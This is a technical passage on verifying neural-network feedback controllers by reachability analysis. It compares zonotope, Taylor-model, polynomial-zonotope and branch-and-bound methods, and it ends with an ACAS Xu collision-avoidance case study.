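- 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3c
- 1.5 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.3d

The conversion loses the curvature. At a = 0 the first variable is 1.7 + 0.4b, but the zonotope allows values up to 2.3 + 0.4b.

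A zonotope of this form can be converted back exactly, since its linear terms become a polynomial and its box becomes the remainder. The network's output usually contains an extra symbol for each unstable neuron, so the algorithm first encloses it in a zonotope of this form.

The algorithm converts the state's Taylor model to a zonotope only to bound the network, and passes the original Taylor model, including its curvature, to the next plant simulation. The links among the state variables are therefore kept, as are linear links among several commands, but the link from state to command is lost because the command's Taylor model has its own variables. Trapiello and colleagues make the same criticism, that the conversions keep first-order links but lose the dependence between the network's input and output.

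In the example loop, losing the command's dependence on x makes the zonotope method less precise than plain intervals. Only the command's range then matters, and plain intervals give a smaller range than the zonotope method's [−1.5, 1.5]. After one period, the zonotope method bounds the state by [−1.75, 1.75], while plain intervals bound it by [−1.5, 1.5]. As future work, Schilling and colleagues suggest computing several output sets with different methods and choosing or combining them.

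The method still worked well on many benchmarks. JuliaReach, which implements it, was the first tool to solve every problem in the 2021 tool competition, with up to 12 state variables. Two problems required dividing the starting set. JuliaReach used 24 boxes and 93 seconds for a unicycle model with a 500-neuron controller, and it took 2,040 seconds for TORA because of heavy splitting. Sherlock, an older tool that approximates the network by a polynomial and can therefore preserve the link between state and command, needed only 30 seconds for TORA. But Sherlock must repeat its analysis for each output of the network. It took 526 seconds on the unicycle, whose controller has two outputs, and its bounds diverged on the double pendulum and the airplane, which have two and six outputs.

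Schilling and colleagues attribute the splitting to coarse zonotope bounds on these two networks. Trapiello and colleagues used the same zonotope rule for ReLU but proved both problems without splitting, though only for the discretised plants. Their results suggest that the splitting was instead needed because the dependence of the command on the state was lost.

### Linear network bounds inside a Taylor model

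Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach avoids the conversion. A linear Taylor model, c + Az plus an interval, is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds. CROWN, which bounds a network between linear functions, normally gives its upper and lower bounds different slopes. DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal, so the bounds form a Taylor model that the plant simulation can use directly.

CROWN also takes a box as input, but the state is a Taylor model c + Az + r, with z in a box and r in the remainder interval. DiffReach therefore adds this linear expression to the network as an extra first layer, with z and r as its inputs. The command is then a linear function of z, the same variables that describe the state, plus a new remainder. The simulation adds the command to the state as a variable with u' = 0.

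The link covers only the part of the state that the polynomial describes, because a remainder is an interval. In the example loop, the state after the first period is 0.5z plus or minus 0.25, where z is the starting state. The zonotope slope then gives a command of −0.5z plus or minus 0.625 for the second period. Adding the two remainders as independent intervals gives a half-width of 0.8125 at the end of the second period, so the set grows again. If the analysis first rewrites the state as 0.75y, with a new variable y in [−1, 1], the half-width is 0.5625. Taylor-model solvers rewrite their sets in new variables for this reason, and DiffReach does so before every integration step.

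Linear Taylor models have a fixed number of coefficients, proportional to the square of the number of state variables. This suits graphics processors, which work fastest on arrays of constant shape, but most of the curvature ends up in the remainder. DiffReach can add terms that multiply time by a state variable, but it reduces them to intervals before bounding the network.

In tests on a quadrotor, DiffReach was about as fast as immrax, which propagates intervals, and its bounds were far tighter. Immrax returned unbounded sets in up to 95% of the runs. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach took 0.2 seconds for 100 steps, and its position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

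Long horizons remain difficult. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude runs whose sets became unbounded, which were 42% of runs before the researchers divided the starting sets.

*CROWN-Reach*, a tool from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines similar methods. It uses bound propagation for the network, Taylor models for the plant, repeated splitting to refine the sets, and sampling to search for violations. According to Shen and Chou, it connects the network and plant through intervals, which discards the dependencies that the Taylor model contains. If so, its precision must come from tight network bounds and splitting.

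### Taylor models through every layer

A linear bound is loose when the network's output curves strongly over the set. Some of the first tools for neural control loops used polynomials. *ReachNN* (2019) approximates the whole network by a polynomial in its inputs and derives the error from a Lipschitz constant. Verisig, also from 2019, rewrites a sigmoid network as a hybrid automaton and analyses it with Flow*, a Taylor-model solver for differential equations. Schilling and colleagues explain that estimates of the Lipschitz constant tend to be too high and that Verisig's automaton grows with the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues add that methods which sample the network's whole input space cannot handle more than a few dimensions.

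POLAR and its successor POLAR-Express work layer by layer instead. Each neuron's value is a Taylor model whose variables are the loop's starting values. For each layer, the tool

1. multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the biases,
2. bounds each neuron's input by an interval,
3. finds a polynomial and an error interval that enclose the activation function on that interval, and
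4. inserts the incoming Taylor model into this polynomial.

After the last layer, the command is a polynomial in the starting values plus a remainder. The state has the same form, so common terms cancel in the plant simulation. The published POLAR-Express algorithm passes Taylor models through every layer, which does not match Shen and Chou's listing of POLAR among the tools that join the two parts through intervals.

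ReLU has a kink at 0, so it has no Taylor expansion there. POLAR-Express uses a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points, with weights that depend on x. For a convex function such as ReLU, this polynomial never lies below the function, and for ReLU the largest gap is at 0. On [−1, 1], the polynomial of order 2 is (1 + x)²/4, and the gap at 0 is 0.25. Lowering the polynomial by half the gap gives

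ReLU(x) = (1 + x)²/4 − 0.125 ± 0.125

Order 1 gives exactly the zonotope rule, with an error of 0.25. Raising the order beyond 2 reduces the error slowly, and at order 4 it is still 0.094. In the example network, the squares from the two neurons cancel and the command is −x ± 0.25. If the analysis again draws a new box at each reading, the half-width after ten periods is 0.009 instead of 0.056.

For smooth activation functions, POLAR-Express computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial. It keeps the one with the smaller remainder after step 4, because the polynomial that fits the activation function better does not always give the tighter result once the incoming Taylor model is inserted.

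The wrapping effect can enlarge the remainders inside the network, since every layer multiplies them by a matrix. Suppose two layers both replace (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), and a and b have remainders of ±1. Drawing a box after each layer gives ±2 and then ±4. But the two layers together double a and b, so ±2 is enough. POLAR-Express therefore stores the original interval and the product of the matrices, and evaluates them only at the end. This makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

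The final polynomials use the starting values as variables, so substituting one starting state gives an enclosure for the trajectory from that state alone. A zonotope whose symbols are no longer linked to the starting set only bounds the states reachable from the whole set.

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 29 combinations of plant and network. Each task was to prove or disprove that the loop meets its requirement, which in most cases meant reaching a target set. POLAR-Express settled all 29, and JuliaReach settled 18 of the 28 that it could run. The researchers also joined alpha-beta-CROWN to Flow* through intervals. This combination settled only 2 of the 29, although its bounds on the network are tight. On an adaptive cruise controller it ran for 1,806 seconds without an answer, while POLAR-Express needed less than 3. Losing the link between the command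 and the state makes the analysis slower as well as less precise, because wide sets slow down the plant simulation.

The POLAR-Express team ran this comparison, and the tools differ in more than how they join the two parts. Still, the interval combination failed on almost every task, as the example loop would suggest. POLAR-Express took about 530 seconds on 12 threads to solve the hardest task, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which none of the other tools solved.

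### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses another set representation that can curve. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) starts from the observation that a network often turns a simple input set into a complicated shape, which convex sets such as zonotopes enclose poorly. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the unknowns:

centre + Σ (products of powers of αᵢ)·gⱼ + Σ βₖ·hₖ

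Here gⱼ and hₖ are fixed vectors, and all αᵢ and βₖ lie between −1 and 1. The αᵢ can appear in several terms, so they describe how the variables depend on one another. Each βₖ appears only once, in a linear term, and covers an independent error. The Taylor model with 0.6a² and 0.6b² above is already a polynomial zonotope, so it would have needed no conversion and would have kept its curvature.

Sums and products of polynomial zonotopes are exact, as long as the analysis keeps all the terms. Only functions that are not polynomials need an approximation. Trapiello and colleagues, who extend their symbolic zonotopes in the same way, give a quadratic rule for unstable ReLU neurons. On [−1, 1] it reads

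ReLU(x) = 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625 ± 0.0625

The error is a quarter of the zonotope rule's and half that of the order-2 Bernstein polynomial. The rule is stated for intervals [l, u] around 0 in which neither end is more than twice as far from 0 as the other, which is where straight lines fit worst. In the example loop, the squared terms cancel again, so the command is −x ± 0.125. The half-width after ten periods is about 0.003, three times the true value.

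The number of terms grows quickly because each layer squares the polynomials from the layer before. Trapiello and colleagues limit the degree or replace small terms with independent errors. Their quadratic method took 0.18 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 3.3 seconds for one with four hidden layers. A control loop needs such a calculation at every reading. Finding the range of a polynomial is also harder than finding that of an affine form, which only requires adding up the coefficients. The analysis needs these ranges at every neuron and again when it compares the set with the unsafe states.

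Wang and colleagues found CORA close to POLAR-Express in speed and tightness on several benchmarks. In the quadrotor task, however, the sets CORA computed did not contain the simulated trajectories, so that version was unsound there. Simulating a few runs and checking that they stay inside the computed sets can reveal such errors, but passing the check does not prove that a tool is sound.

### Where Taylor expansions fail on wide sets

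Smooth controllers and plants also require choosing which polynomial should replace a sigmoid, a tanh or a fraction. Xie and Alanwar compare Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials within the same polynomial-zonotope method, so that only the type of polynomial differs.

How far a Taylor series converges depends on the function's behaviour at complex numbers as well as real ones. The Taylor series of 1/(1 + 25x²) around 0, for instance, diverges for |x| > 0.2, although the function is smooth for every real x. This is because the denominator is zero at 0.2i and −0.2i, and a Taylor series converges only inside a disc around its centre that contains no such singularity.

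The error of a Chebyshev approximation falls geometrically as the degree increases if the function has no singularity in some ellipse whose foci are the ends of the interval. The ellipse can be arbitrarily thin, so a singularity off the real line slows convergence but does not prevent it.

Xie and Alanwar turn this into a theorem about guaranteed error bounds. Suppose the nearest singularities are two simple poles, mirror images of each other off the real line, at distance d from the centre of the interval. For high degrees N, a Taylor polynomial can meet an error tolerance δ only up to a half-width of about

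d·δ^(1/N)

For a small tolerance this is less than d, and beyond d, raising the degree increases the error. A Chebyshev polynomial can meet the tolerance on an interval of any half-width w, and the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has its nearest poles at πi and −πi, so the limit around 0 is about 3.14. On the interval [−4, 4], the largest errors are:

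| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid itself always lies between 0 and 1, so the Taylor bounds are useless here. Bernstein polynomials remain valid but improve slowly.

Steeper functions have closer poles. Some controllers blend two modes with a gate such as 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), which switches faster when τ is smaller. Its nearest poles are at ±πτi, and their distance from the centre m of an interval is √(m² + π²τ²). This distance is smallest at m = 0, so Taylor expansions cover the narrowest sets where the controller switches.

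In closed loops, the gain was much smaller than in the table. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version could handle starting sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could for a pendulum, a plant with a rational damping term and a plant with a sigmoid gate. For TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers, the factors were 1.34 and 1.67. For some starting sets on the rational and gated plants, only the Chebyshev version proved safety. Earlier runs showed larger gains, which shrank once the researchers gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds as well. Both versions also compute a new box at every step, and the resulting wrapping effect limits them equally.

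On the starting sets of the published benchmarks, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agreed to eight digits. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed when the TORA starting set was made 76 times as wide, while the Chebyshev version lasted until 102 times. Doubling the Taylor degree did not help.

The theory also predicts where the choice hardly matters:

- If the plant's equations are polynomials, there is nothing to approximate. The two versions gave identical results in all 280 paired runs.
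- Sine, cosine and the exponential function have no singularities at all. Chebyshev polynomials can then handle sets at most twice as wide.
- Some singularities lie on the real line, such as the centre of a gravitational field. The set must stay away from them anyway, and the measured factor was 1.02.
- ReLU is piecewise linear and has no poles. Xie and Alanwar measured no difference in a closed loop with a ReLU controller, and on separate ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse.

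An analyst can therefore judge this before running a tool by comparing the width of the expected sets with the distance to the nearest singularity of each function in the loop.

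## When the analysis cannot decide: finding the cause and refining

An "unknown" verdict does not settle whether the loop can enter the unsafe set E. No refinement will prove an unsafe loop safe, so the analyst should look for a real violation before refining the analysis.

### Looking for a real violation

The search starts with ordinary simulation, from random points in the starting set and from its corners, where the variables take their extreme values. In the 2026 competition, one corner was enough for two benchmarks. The first is a double pendulum whose angles and angular velocities all start between 1 and 1.3 and must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The second is an airplane that must not drift more than 1 unit sideways within 2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach started both from the highest value of every variable. The pendulum violated its requirement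 within eighteen control periods and the airplane within seven. (The pendulum's controller is the one labelled "more robust".)

The analyst then confirms a bad run with validated simulation from that single point, as CORA and JuliaReach do. For the pendulum, the violation is confirmed once the interval for one variable lies entirely outside the allowed range. JuliaReach needed 0.4 seconds for the pendulum and 1.9 seconds for the airplane.

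If the enclosure lies only partly in E, shorter integration steps or a starting state whose run goes deeper into E may resolve the case. When the controller chooses from a finite list of commands, the scores of two commands may be too close to separate even for a single starting state, and the enclosure then branches. A neighbouring starting state usually avoids the tie.

When no run enters E, the margin by which the closest run misses it is still useful, because an enclosure can only succeed if its surplus is smaller than that margin. In the competition's spacecraft docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. One allowed starting state has a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403. No tool proved this benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear form of the requirement, but the thin margin probably matters too, since JuliaReach succeeds once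 its developers halve the range of starting velocities.

### Finding the part that adds the width

The next step is to measure growth per period, which is the width of the enclosure at the end of a period divided by its width at the start. The analyst compares this with the growth in the spread of simulated runs, then repeats the analysis with one part replaced. For the example loop with separate intervals, the results are:

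| Test, starting from [−1, 1] unless stated | Growth in the first period |
|---|---|
| Full analysis | 1.5 |
| Range of sampled network outputs in place of the network bound | 1.5 |
| Command fixed at a single value | 1 |
| Start from a single point | no width appears |
| Spread of simulated runs | 0.5 |

Replacing the network bound with sampled outputs does not change the growth, so the bound is not the cause. When the command is fixed, the plant's enclosure keeps its width, as the true set would, so the simulation is not the cause either. The growth must therefore come from combining the network analysis with the simulation.

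If replacing the network bound with sampled outputs sharply reduces the growth, the network bound is too loose. If the enclosure widens noticeably from a single starting point, the integration error is too large. If it widens under a fixed command much faster than simulated runs spread under the same command, the cause is dependency or wrapping in the plant. The tests are worth repeating in the period where the growth jumps, because the cause can change, for instance when the set reaches a region where a second command becomes possible.

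These replacements are only for diagnosis. Sampled outputs can miss a command that the network would return, so an enclosure built from them cannot prove the controller safe.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it reduces | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter integration steps | Truncation error | Time grows with the number of steps, and wrapping may increase |
| Higher integration order | Truncation error | Higher derivatives, whose cost rises steeply with the number of variables |
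| Finer network domain | Surplus in the network bound | A slower calculation for every set in every period |
| Command carried as a function of the state | Combinations of state and command that never occur | Larger expressions in the plant simulation |
| Higher merging limit Γ | Surplus from merged boxes | One more simulation and network analysis per period for each extra pair |
| Splitting the starting set | Almost every kind of surplus | The number of cells multiplies with each variable split |

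The choice of which remedy to try first should depend on the diagnosis. In the example loop, shorter steps, a higher order and a finer network domain would all take more time without changing the result, as long as only intervals pass between the two parts. Splitting helps even then, so it is tempting to use it for everything.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting divides the starting set into cells and analyses each one separately. Every allowed start lies in some cell, so the loop is safe if every cell is safe. A confirmed violation in any cell shows that the loop is unsafe. The cells are independent, so they can be analysed in parallel.

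Take a cell of the example loop with centre c and width w. The network's output lies within w/2 of −c, so after one period the interval analysis gives

c ± 0.5w + 0.5·(−c ± 0.5w) = 0.5c ± 0.75w

The outermost cell has its centre at 1 − 0.5w, so all cells together reach out to 0.5 + 0.5w. The true value is 0.5, and narrow cells come as close to it as the analyst likes. But each cell is now 1.5 times as wide as before, and it widens by the same factor in every later period unless the analyst splits it again. With w = 0.5, the half-width of the whole enclosure develops as follows:

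| Period | No splitting | Four cells, split once | Cells of width 0.5, split again every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.94 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 2.86 | 0.508 |

States beyond 2 are unsafe, so with four cells the analysis first returns "unknown" in the sixth period instead of the second. If it splits only at the start, the cells must be narrow enough to stay within that limit after growing in every later period. A proof over ten periods then takes 29 cells, and one over twenty periods takes 1,663. If the analysis splits again in every period, a half-width of h becomes 0.5h + 0.5w, which shrinks towards w however long the horizon is.

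Two cells are enough to prove this loop safe forever. With w = 1, the boxes after one period reach exactly to −1 and 1, and no state during the period lies outside that range. The enclosure has returned to the starting set, so the same two cells cover every later period.

The zonotope bound improves even more with a cut at x = 0. On each side of it, both hidden neurons are stable, the bound on the command is exactly −x, and the step is exact. The state never changes sign, so later periods need no further cuts. A cut at 0.5 would have helped much less, because both neurons are still unstable on the cell [−1, 0.5], where the command bound only tightens from −x ± 0.5 to −x ± 0.33. Three equal cells would also do worse than the two cells split at 0, because the middle one would still be inexact.

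The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Splitting each variable into ten intervals produces 10,000 cells in four dimensions and 10¹² in twelve. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) therefore describes splitting as most useful for input sets that are large but have few dimensions. Variables that start at a single value or have little influence on the result don't need to be split.

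The competition's quadrotor shows how quickly splitting can become impractical. Six of its variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach proves the requirement in about ten seconds if they start between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full set with cells of that size would take 100⁶, or 10¹², runs, about 300,000 years of computing. CROWN-Reach solved the same task with 1,024 cells in just under an hour. Tightening the method before splitting can therefore save far more time than faster hardware.

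### Choosing where and when to split

Cells of equal size waste effort in easy regions, where they are as fine as in difficult ones. Splitting only at the start also wastes effort, as the example loop showed. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) partitions the set again at every time step and uses two levels of cells. The network analysis runs once on each large cell, and the plant simulation on smaller cells inside it. This suits a loop in which the plant needs finer cells than the network.

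The method in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* also chooses which cells to divide as it runs. On a simple discrete-time plant with two variables, it took 0.83 seconds and returned a set of area 0.0075. ReachMM, which does not adapt its partition, took 1.47 seconds and returned a set of area 0.0090. Trapiello and colleagues use the permanent symbols of their zonotopes to guide how they split the starting set, because these symbols still link later states to the starting variables.

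Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, treat the choice of splits as a search. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, unrolls the whole horizon into one large graph with a copy of the network and the plant for each time step. It then applies branch-and-bound, a search that divides a problem only where its current bounds are inconclusive:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the quantity that the requirement concerns.
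2. If the bounds prove the requirement, drop the subproblem. If the search finds a counterexample, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, choose the most promising split, add the resulting subproblems to the list and start again.

The requirement holds once the list is empty, because every trajectory of a subproblem belongs to at least one of the parts it is split into. A split can divide the range of a state variable at any time step or the range of a neuron's input. To compare these options, CLIPPER computes how sensitive the bound is to each node of the graph and splits where the sensitivity is largest.

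CLIPPER can compute reachable sets in two ways. Concrete reachability draws a box around the state after every step and starts the next step from that box. It is fast but discards the links among variables and between steps. Symbolic reachability preserves these links by carrying linear bounds in the starting state and the disturbances through many steps. It still needs concrete reachability first, because a linear bound on a curved function is valid only over a known range. CLIPPER uses the concrete method by default and applies the symbolic one to the steps at which the check fails.

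When a set is split partway through the horizon, the bounds for each half are valid only for trajectories that pass through that half, so each half needs its own boxes for all later steps. Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting at any step with splitting only the starting set, using 96 subproblems in both cases. For a unicycle model, splitting at any step gave a final set with 1.4 times smaller volume and took 25% longer. For a rotating rigid body, the volume was 1.7 times smaller and the analysis took 15% longer.

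On the competition benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a neuron. Most of the error that mattered came from the plant. In the first pass, only 7 of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable. A finer network domain would have helped little on these loops. This finding depends on CLIPPER's plant bounds, which are linear and therefore coarser than Taylor models. With tighter plant bounds, the network could account for a larger share of the error.

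The researchers tested CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 benchmark instances. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7. These counts include four instances whose requirement fails, where a tool only had to compute a set. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold, only one more than CORA. CORA was faster on the unicycle (13 seconds against 79) and on two robot navigation tasks. The researchers suspect that wrapping loosens CLIPPER's boxes when the vehicle turns. CLIPPER's advantage is much clearer over older solvers that use a similar plant description, which took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the unicycle.

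All these results concern discrete-time systems. CLIPPER replaces the differential equation with Euler steps and bounds neither the error of those steps nor the motion between them, which can change the answer. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirements for the single pendulum and for two of the TORA controllers in continuous time, but all three requirements fail in the Euler versions. An analyst can use the same search for a continuous plant, but must get the plant bounds from validated simulation.

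An argument that ignores the network is worth trying before refining a difficult cell. Akinwande and colleagues use one for an emergency braking system with a camera-based controller, where an earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. The controller's output cannot fall below zero, and the car loses some speed even at zero. If the car would stop in time under that weakest braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does. Checking this takes microseconds.

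### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A forward analysis is usually least precise near the end of the horizon, because its over-approximation error has grown over many periods. A backward analysis starts at that end and computes the states from which the loop could enter E within the next few steps. The forward set then only has to avoid those states.

In the example loop, the state halves in every period, so only a state beyond 4 can still be beyond 2 one period later. The interval analysis gives [−1.5, 1.5] after the first period, which contains no such state. The state at the end of the second period is therefore safe, although its forward box, [−2.25, 2.25], overlaps the unsafe set. The backward set is exact here, but in general it is also an enclosure and can be as loose as the forward one.

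*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward reachability analysis. To prove safety, FABRIC needs a backward set that includes every state that may reach E, because leaving one out would make the proof unsound. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, it instead needs a backward set containing only states that must reach the goal, and the forward set has to fit inside it.

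Backward steps take a lot of computation because the solver has to find which earlier states could lead into a given set, and at first it must search the entire operating region. FABRIC therefore repeats each backward calculation, using the box it just found as the new search region, until the box stops shrinking much. For the rotating rigid body, this made the backward sets about 200 times smaller in volume. FABRIC also limits the computation by keeping the backward part short. It analysed 47 of the unicycle's 50 steps forwards and only 3 backwards.

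The experiments covered three controllers of different sizes for each of three systems and compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone:

| System | Forward only | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

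For the largest unicycle controller, FABRIC was about seven times faster. A forward run can check both kinds of requirement at once, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so when both matter it is only 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the unicycle. On TORA, the backward steps took more time than they saved. FABRIC is therefore worth trying when the forward analysis is slow and the trouble appears in the last few periods. Like CLIPPER, it handles only discrete-time systems, and it requires a ReLU controller.

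*BernBRS* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to the backward problem for networks built on Bernstein polynomials. It can split several neurons at once. If each of p neurons may lie below, inside or above a central range, there are 3ᵖ combinations, but BernBRS nests the cases so that there are at most 2p + 1 subproblems. For five neurons, that is 11 instead of 243. The method processes the subproblems with the largest estimated volume first and stops when none is left or a fixed budget runs out.

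### Training a controller that is easier to prove

If the design is still open, the analyst can also ask for a different controller. The competition's navigation task shows how much this can help. A robot starts within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each direction and must reach a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds without touching a square obstacle in between. Two networks of the same size perform the task. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outcomes in simulated runs, and the second with the same kind of learning on sets of states instead of single states.

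| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 cells | 22 s, 25 cells |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |

The difference comes from the weights alone, because the architecture, plant and requirement are identical. It also appears in tools that use different kinds of sets, so the training did not merely exploit a quirk of one tool.

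Wendl, Koller and colleagues describe the method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each training step, the program surrounds the current state with a small box, represents the box as a zonotope and passes it through the network using the same kind of rules as a verifier. This produces a set of possible commands. The training objective includes the usual term, which improves the command at the centre of the set, and a penalty that grows with the set's width. The network therefore learns to do its task while keeping the verifier's bounds narrow.

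Wendl and colleagues tried three methods that train against individual bad inputs, and none improved the guaranteed worst-case performance over ordinary training. The resulting controllers withstood the attacks used in training, but a proof has to cover every input in the set. With set-based training, verification succeeded for disturbances up to nine times as large.

The simpler version of the method, which penalizes only the width of the command set, took 1.9 times as long to train as the ordinary controller on the navigation task. A version that also passes sets through the network that estimates future rewards took 5.3 times as long. Training on sets can also worsen performance. A quadrotor controller trained this way reached its target height more slowly, and some controllers did worse than ordinary ones when disturbances were small or absent.

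The example loop suggests one reason for this. A network that always returned 0 would have the narrowest command set, but it would no longer push the state back towards zero. Too strong a penalty on wide command sets can therefore weaken the feedback that keeps the sets of states narrow, as the proof requires. The designer has to balance the two parts of the objective and then run the whole analysis on the new network, because training provides no guarantee.

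## A worked proof: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

Clavière and colleagues tried their procedure on ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft. They proved most of their starting set safe, and later work on the same networks helps explain what the undecided part may contain.

### The system and its networks

ACAS Xu gives a drone turning instructions to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

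The designers computed the advisories in advance by dynamic programming and stored a score for each in lookup tables. The scores depend on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe a grid of 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The tables take up more than 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

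Forty-five neural networks can replace the tables, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, a thousandth of the number of table entries. When neither aircraft climbs or descends and both share one altitude, they have no vertical separation left to lose. That time then stays at zero, and the controller needs only five of the networks.

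Many researchers know these networks as a benchmark for analysing a network by itself. A typical property is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ten such properties, which make 186 problems, each with a 116-second time limit. A network that satisfies all ten properties can still steer the drone into a collision.

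### The model of an encounter

Clavière and colleagues describe the encounter from the drone's point of view. The intruder is at position (x, y), with x to the right and y ahead, and ψ is its heading relative to the drone's, measured anticlockwise. With a turn rate u in radians per second, the motion follows

x' = −v_int·sin ψ + u·y

y' = v_int·cos ψ − v_own − u·x

ψ' = −u

The terms u·y and u·x appear because the axes turn with the drone. The remaining choices are:

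| Part of the model | Value |
|---|---|
| Drone's speed, v_own | 700 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed, v_int | 600 ft/s |
| Intruder's path | Straight |
| First detection | At a distance of 8,000 ft |
| Collision | Distance below 500 ft |
| End of the encounter | Distance above 8,000 ft |
| Control period | 1 s |
| Delay of each command | One period, with no turn during the first |
| Horizon | 20 s |

Each start places the intruder on the 8,000-foot circle with a heading that points into the circle. This leaves out some slow encounters. For example, an intruder straight ahead that flies in the same direction as the drone has a heading that points out of the circle, yet the drone gains on it by 100 feet per second. The drone would take 75 seconds to come within 500 feet of it, far beyond the horizon, so a proof for such encounters would need a larger starting set and a longer horizon.

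### The experiment

The starting set must be split. A single box around the whole circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft collide, so the first check would fail.

Clavière and colleagues divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the headings at each arc into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians. This gave 198,764 cells, and they enclosed each one in a box. They analysed every cell with DynIBEX for the plant and ReluVal for the networks, using ten integration steps per control period and keeping at most five pairs of box and command.

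If the procedure could not prove a cell safe, it halved the cell in x, y and ψ and analysed each of the eight smaller cells. It could split each of these once more, so one original cell could become 64.

The run took about 12 days on a computer with 24 processor cores, or about five seconds per original cell. The researchers measured the result as a percentage of the starting set:

c = (100/198,764) · (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64)

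Here n₀ is the number of original cells that the procedure proved safe, n₁ the number proved after one split and n₂ the number proved after two. A cell counts as 5/8 if five eighths of its smaller boxes were proved safe. The result was 90.3%, which leaves the equivalent of about 19,300 original cells undecided. The percentage is slightly rough because, where an arc runs diagonally, some of the smaller boxes contain almost none of it but count as much as the others.

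For each proved cell, the drone stays clear of the intruder from first detection until the intruder is out of range again.

### Where the undecided starts lay

Most of the difficulty came from intruders that approached from ahead and to one side. The procedure proved only about 75% of these starts safe, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. A 500-foot stretch of the circle took about 50,000 seconds to analyze in these regions and at most about 1,000 seconds elsewhere. Starts behind the drone are easy because the intruder is slower, so it falls back and leaves the circle unless the drone turns.

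The map was roughly symmetrical between left and right, as expected from a controller that treats both sides alike. Clavière and colleagues conclude that the most critical encounters may be from the side rather than from straight ahead. The map alone can't establish this, because a low percentage may reflect the analysis as much as the controller. For example, boxes grow when the axes turn with the drone, and merging adds further states. Clavière and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributed.

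The researchers propose using the map during flight. When the drone first detects an intruder, a monitor would look up the cell and switch to a more robust controller if that cell is not proved. One lookup per encounter is enough, because the proof for a cell covers the rest of the encounter. If sensor error means the measured position and heading could belong to several cells, the monitor may leave the networks in control only if all of those cells are proved.

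They also suggest using the map to choose new training data for the difficult regions. The retrained networks would then need a new proof.

The 9.7% is a share of the possible starting states. Real traffic is not spread evenly over those states, so the monitor may switch in a different share of encounters.

### A collision that no network could prevent

Clavière and colleagues left the search for real collisions in the undecided cells to future work, but a hand calculation determines whether one starting state in their model leads to a collision.

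Suppose the intruder is 8,000 feet straight ahead and flies directly at the drone. The initial command is no turn and lasts one second, during which the distance shrinks by 1,300 feet to 6,700. The most the controller can do after that is to order a strong turn and keep it up. At 700 feet per second and 3 degrees (0.05236 radians) per second, the drone follows a circle of radius

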